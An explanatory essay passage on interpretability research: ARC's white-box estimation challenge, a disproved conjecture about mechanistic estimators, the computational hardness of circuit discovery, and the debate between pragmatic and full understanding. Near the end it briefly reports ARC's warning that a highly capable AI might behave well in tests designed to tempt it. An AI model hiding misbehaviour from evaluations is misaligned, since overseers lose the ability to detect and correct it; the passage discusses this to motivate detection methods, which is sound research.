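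Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that ARC's method breaks down as networks get deeper, and invites others to improve on it. In the contest's first main phase, the networks had 32 layers of 256 units. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. Sampling therefore still seems to be ahead for deep networks. The organisers made the next networks wider and shallower to give methods like ARC's a better chance.

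A stronger form of the matching sampling principle has failed. With N samples, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N, so adding up the errors for N = 1, 2, 3, … gives a sum proportional to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic method always does well enough to keep the sum of its own squared errors finite. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. An unreleased OpenAI model found the counterexample, and they verified it with Lean, a program for checking proofs. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, which requires only matching sampling.

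The conjecture attracted Hilton and colleagues because it might have replaced the vague word "mechanistic" with a condition that AI systems could test. Even if the conjecture had been true, the condition would have been an imperfect substitute, because some methods that spread their samples evenly also keep the sum finite, though they are not mechanistic. They call the result only a small setback for the principle itself. That is reasonable, but the principle is also hard to refute because its central term has no formal definition.

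### How hard the search is in general

Full explanations might take too much computation to find. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies this problem for circuits in networks made of layers of ordinary units. It defines a range of circuit queries, which are precise questions such as "is there a set of at most k units that gives the same output as the whole network on this input?"

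Many of these queries are intractable. A network with 40 hidden units has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, subsets of units. If P ≠ NP, a widely believed conjecture in computer science, then for many queries no method can avoid such exponential growth on every network. Many queries stay hard even when quantities such as the size of the circuit are small, or when an approximate answer would do. Finding a circuit that works on all inputs is generally harder than finding one that works on a single input.

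More modest queries can be easy. Suppose we switch off the units in a fixed order, and the output is right with none off and wrong with all off. At some point, switching off one more unit must change the output from right to wrong. We can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 units. The units still on just before that point give the right output, and they include at least one that the set cannot do without. Adolfi and colleagues call this set a quasi-minimal circuit. It may still contain many useless units, so it is a much weaker answer than the smallest circuit.

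These worst-case results mean that no efficient method will answer the hard queries for every possible network, including networks designed to be as confusing as possible. Trained networks are a small and unusual subset, and they may have regularities that make the queries easier to answer, such as the repeated use of a few frequencies in modular addition. Weight-sparse training is an attempt to create such regularities. But worst-case hardness doesn't imply that trained networks are easy, and a researcher who claims to have found the smallest circuit in a large model should be able to explain how they ruled out the alternatives.

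The 432-weight network has only 65,536 subsets of hidden units, so a computer could test them all on a batch of inputs. Computational hardness therefore doesn't explain why this network is difficult to explain either. Testing every subset would show which units matter for those inputs, but not why the network is right 95.3% of the time.

### Full understanding or useful results

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It argued for pragmatic interpretability: choosing a problem that matters for safety, trying the simplest method that might work, and measuring success on a concrete task. Earlier that year, the team had found that simple probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did.

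The best argument for seeking partial rather than full understanding is that partial understanding already has uses, while full understanding has not been achieved at a useful scale. For example, subtracting a toxic persona direction makes a misaligned model behave better, although nobody has traced the circuits involved. Testing an explanation on a concrete task also exposes mistakes that a researcher could otherwise miss for a long time because the explanation is neat.

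The Alignment Research Center (ARC) takes the ambitious side, arguing that researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding very complex models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. Large language models can easily do the tasks in ARC's collection, so anyone who hopes to understand those models completely should first be able to understand networks with a few hundred weights.

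The better argument for seeking a complete explanation is that an estimate deduced from the whole network could in principle detect dangerous behaviour that no test has produced. Researchers usually check probes and steering directions against examples of the behaviour in question, but the Alignment Research Center warns that a highly intelligent system may not misbehave in tests designed to tempt it. Without such examples, a pragmatic researcher has no task on which to measure success.

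For decisions about today's models, the pragmatic side has the stronger case, because nobody can yet make such an estimate competitively for a trained network with 432 weights. But this doesn't show that pragmatic methods can rule out rare behaviour. The two sides also overlap in practice, since ARC cares more about estimating small probabilities than about understanding for its own sake, and says that partial success could be useful.

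The ambitious approach may also come to need less human work. Hilton and colleagues say they should not have spent about a person-year on a formal problem when they could have predicted that AI systems would probably soon be able to solve it. They have since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for AI systems that are even better at technical problems. Those systems can help most with precisely stated problems, and ARC has not yet found a precise statement of the matching sampling principle.
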